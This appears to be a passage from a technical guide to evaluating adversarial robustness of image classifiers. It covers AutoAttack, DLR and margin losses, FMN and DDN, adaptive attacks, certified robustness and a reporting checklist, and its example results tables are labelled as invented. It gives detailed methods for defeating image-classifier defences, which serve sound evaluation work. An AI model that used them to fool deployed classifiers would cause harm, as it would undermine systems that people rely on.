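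DLR probably did better than the margin loss in the table because of its denominator. Croce and Hein point out that the denominator favours images where one wrong class is close to the correct class and the third-ranked class is far behind, which steers the search towards a change of label. A constant logit scale doesn't explain the difference, since rescaling the logits doesn't change the sign of the margin loss's gradient either. On individual models, the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

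The DLR loss needs at least three classes. Its targeted version also uses the fourth-largest logit, so it needs at least four. For a two-class model, the evaluator can use the margin loss.

### Defences that lost accuracy under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for every model but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The table shows robust accuracy for five CIFAR-10 defences at L∞ budgets of 8/255 or 0.031.

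| Defence | Reported | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Level-set training | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
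| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Wang and Zhang's bilateral adversarial training had seemed to resist PGD with both cross-entropy and the margin loss. Untargeted APGD-DLR reduced the accuracy of the model in the table to 40.3%, and targeting each wrong class in turn reduced it to 33.6%. An untargeted search can move toward one wrong class and miss an adversarial example that is easier to reach in another.

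APGD-CE barely affected the level-set model because its cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. FAB found no adversarial examples against k-winners-take-all, whose gradients are noisy. Square Attack did well there because it doesn't use gradients.

PGD with cross-entropy can still overestimate robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a 2025 paper on fast adversarial training, reports 51.31% accuracy for its method under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. For models with useful gradients, the full AutoAttack set may add little to its two APGD attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that FAB and Square Attack broke no images that the APGD attacks had not already broken.

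### Faster attacks for measuring distance

AutoAttack is less useful for comparing undefended models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it reduced nearly all of them to less than 10% accuracy, so the researchers used a weaker test. A distance curve can distinguish such models without weakening the attack.

DDN and the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor, Brendel and colleagues can produce that curve without the Carlini-Wagner attack's slow search over c.

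Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it estimates how far away the decision boundary is. Write m for the correct class's lead in logits. For L2, the new budget is

ε = ‖δ‖₂ + m/‖∇m‖₂

For L∞, FMN measures δ by its L∞ distance and divides m by the gradient's L1 norm. In the earlier two-input example, m was 1 and the gradient was (3, 4), so FMN's first estimates would be 1/5 = 0.20 for L2 and 1/7 ≈ 0.143 for L∞. Both are exact because that classifier is linear. On a real network such estimates are approximate, so after its first success FMN shrinks or enlarges the budget by a small percentage at each step, much as DDN does.

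| | Carlini-Wagner L2 | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | margin loss | cross-entropy | margin loss |
| Control of distance | search over c | rescales δ to a chosen length | projects δ to a changing budget |
| Pixel limits | tanh variable | clipping | clipping |
| Optimiser | Adam | normalised gradient steps | normalised gradient steps |

The Carlini-Wagner attack can run for up to 90,000 iterations, about 90 times as many as a 1,000-step run of DDN or FMN and 900 times as many as Foolbox's default of 100 steps for DDN. Using fewer iterations doesn't seem to produce larger distances, since DDN led the L2 ranking in *AttackBench*. An evaluator can run DDN or FMN on every image and the full Carlini-Wagner attack on a sample, then keep the smallest distance found for each image.

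### Why a fixed set of attacks isn't enough

A defence can interfere with any fixed set of attacks, whether or not its developers intended it to. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. The evaluator works out which part of the defence would stop a standard attack, then changes the loss, the gradient or the starting point to get around it. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried to design adaptive attacks against them.

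RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy found by any known attack. Comparing the two shows what adaptive attacks can add. The table gives four CIFAR-10 examples.

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack | What the stronger attack used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on a 2024 model | 75.28% | 73.10% | a smooth approximation on the backward pass |
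| MeanSparse on a 2023 model | 72.08% | 68.94% | the same approximation |
| Neural ODE classifier | 71.28% | 64.20% | examples transferred from the model it was built on |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack |

MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that removes small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise the 2024 model's accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but under the adaptive attack, accuracy was 73.10%, slightly below the original model's. The 2023 model's apparent gain of 1.0 point likewise became a loss of 2.1 points. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench shows an apparent gain of 2.1 points becoming a loss of 0.4. These three tests therefore provide no evidence that MeanSparse made the models more robust.

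*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Margin Decomposition, a general-purpose attack, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. In the margin loss, one logit's gradient can overwhelm the other's and push the search in a poor direction. Margin Decomposition avoids this by attacking the two terms separately before combining them.

Randomised defences need their own version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step and let Square Attack accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs of the model. They left out FAB because it returns images very close to the decision boundary, where a new random draw can easily restore the correct label. Carlini-Wagner examples with κ = 0 have the same weakness. The modified attack reduced the accuracy of one randomised classifier, En₅RN, from a reported 51.5% to 45.6%.

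RobustBench avoids some of these difficulties by generally excluding defences with zero gradients, randomness or an optimisation loop inside the model. These features obstructed attacks on many of the defences Athalye and colleagues tested. RobustBench's maintainers argue that AutoAttack is usually accurate for the remaining models, and they invite adaptive attacks to complement it. Evaluators testing an excluded type of defence can't rely on the standard AutoAttack score.

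### Automating the evaluation

Defences that process the image before classifying it have become harder to evaluate. One example is diffusion purification, which adds noise to the image and then uses a generative model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. According to Talluri, its apparent robustness collapsed in 2025 when researchers computed the gradients correctly and used enough random draws. Talluri recommends at least 50 draws for randomised defences, compared with the 20 that Croce and Hein used.

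Talluri's program, Auto-ART, checks for misleading gradients, called gradient masking, before running the attacks that need the most computation. When it flagged a model's setup for masking, it was right 92% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed, so finding no masking isn't enough reason to skip the attacks.

AI agents can also write adaptive attacks. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in which one agent broke 75% of defences presented as tidy exercises but only 13% of those in their original research code. Another agent, using a stronger model, broke 54% of the first group and 21% of the second. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do.

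An evaluator can check an agent's successful attacks by running the model on the returned images and measuring their distances.

### The best results in 2026

Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Some published results are higher than those on the leaderboard. All accuracies below are for L∞ attacks.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
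|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, first on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2, not on RobustBench | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse, highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The first model was trained on 300 million synthetic images and the ordinary training data. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, presented the second in 2025, a vision transformer that also used synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' model has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the same leaderboard, so the best result has risen by about 30 points. Attacks still fool the first model on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

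The ImageNet figure needs more caution because it comes from a MeanSparse model, and adaptive attacks erased MeanSparse's gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also isn't the highest published score. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that ViT-g, a very large vision transformer, beat the previous ImageNet record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points. That record was just under 60%, so ViT-g's accuracy was about 71%.

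Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unmodified images. Bunzel compared RobustBench models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, both for L∞. The CIFAR-10 figure is approximate because about half of all the comparisons, though none of those on ImageNet, used networks of only a similar design.

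### Proofs that no adversarial example exists

A proof of robustness, or certificate, gives a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven accuracy of at least 32.24%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the two, so no attack can lower the measured accuracy by more than another 0.40 points.

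Croce and Hein give a similar example on MNIST, a model with a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% under attack. Its developers had reported 96.38%, and AutoAttack reduced that to 93.96%. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images.

The certified CIFAR-10 model is correct on 44.73% of unmodified images, less than half the accuracy of the leaderboard's top model. A defender therefore has to choose between low accuracy with a guarantee and much higher accuracy that a new attack might reduce.

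Randomised smoothing gives certificates for larger networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p, above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 distance below

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.58. The evaluator has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence. It applies to the majority vote, and a single run of the network has no such guarantee.

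A certificate for one distance may also guarantee little under another. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 distance of 1.74, well beyond 0.58. Verification software can be wrong too. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established neural-network verifiers.

### Are small pixel changes the right test?

Real attackers often have no reason to keep their changes small in L0, L2, L∞ or any other Lp distance. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian et al., 2025) surveys attacks that use printed patches, patterned eyeglass frames and textured objects. These attacks can change the affected pixels by any amount, but they must work under different lighting and from different angles. The survey also describes measures of visual similarity, such as SSIM and LPIPS, that are designed to match human perception better than Lp distances do.

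Robustness to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to others. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark of 16 defended models under nine attack types at 20 strengths. When the evaluators used the worst result across the attacks, accuracy fell below random guessing.

Robustness to small pixel changes also doesn't make a model classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images to which pairs of robust ImageNet models assigned different labels with high confidence, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images generated using a pair that included it.

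That result is less bad than it sounds, because the two models chose opposite labels and so their average agreement with people had to be 50%. The more informative test covered 17 other robust models that were not used to generate the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

The main defence of Lp tests is Carlini and colleagues' argument that the tests set a minimum standard for robustness. A failure is also hard to dispute, because anyone can measure whether a perturbation is within the budget, and at small budgets the original label almost always still applies. RobustBench adds that Lp-robust models have uses outside security, for example in transfer learning and in making models easier to interpret.

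These arguments justify using Lp tests to reject a model, but not to approve one for a setting where attackers can do more than make Lp-bounded changes. For example, an evaluator of a road-sign classifier should also test it with printed patches and photographs taken from several angles.

### What to report

A report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test:

- The distance, the budget ε, the pixel scale, what the attacker can see, and whether the attack is targeted.
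- The exact attack, including its loss, step size, number of steps and restarts. For MI-FGSM, add μ. For the original Carlini-Wagner attack, add κ and the settings of the search for c. If "C&W" means PGD with the margin loss, the report should say so.
- The library and its version. RobustBench recommends installing the latest code directly from its repository, where the code can change without a new version number, so the report should also give the commit identifier.
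- Accuracy without an attack, both for the defended model and for an undefended model of the same design.
- The number of test images, how the evaluator chose them, and the margin of error.
- Robust accuracy at several budgets, or a distance curve.
- Any changes made to attack this particular defence, and the results of the checks for failed attacks.
- The spread over several training runs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* describes a fast training method that collapses in about half its runs, so a single run could give a very misleading score.
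- The share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack.

The following table uses invented results to show how an evaluator might report a test of a CIFAR-10 model that filters its input before classifying it. The test uses 1,000 randomly chosen images, untargeted attacks with full access to the model and an L∞ budget of 8/255. An undefended model of the same design has 95.1% accuracy without an attack.

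| Attack | Code | Settings | Images still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 860 |
| MI-FGSM, cross-entropy | Torchattacks 3.5.1 | 40 steps of 1/255, μ = 1, no restarts | 571 |
| PGD, margin loss | own code, commit 3f2a91c | 200 steps of 1/255, 5 restarts | 538 |
| AutoAttack | own copy, commit 8d07be4 | standard version | 514 |
| MI-FGSM transfer | Torchattacks 3.5.1 | four source models, averaged logits, 10 steps of 2/255 | 747 |
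| Adaptive PGD, margin loss | own code, commit 3f2a91c | as above, with a smooth approximation of the filter | 502 |
| **Worst case for each image** | – | all the attacks above | **497** |

The robust accuracy to report is 49.7%, because the model classified 497 of the 1,000 images correctly under every attack. The adaptive attack alone left 502 correctly classified, so the other attacks succeeded on five images where it failed. With 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Testing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would reduce it to about 1 point.

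A second table can give the L2 distance curve. For each image, these invented results use the smallest distance found by either 1,000 steps of DDN or a full Carlini-Wagner run with κ = 0, nine search steps and 10,000 iterations per step. Both attacks use the smooth approximation of the filter.

| L2 budget | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 86.0% | 73.4% | 58.9% | 27.1% | 2.2% |

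The median distance here is about 0.64, counting the 140 images that the model already misclassified as distance 0.
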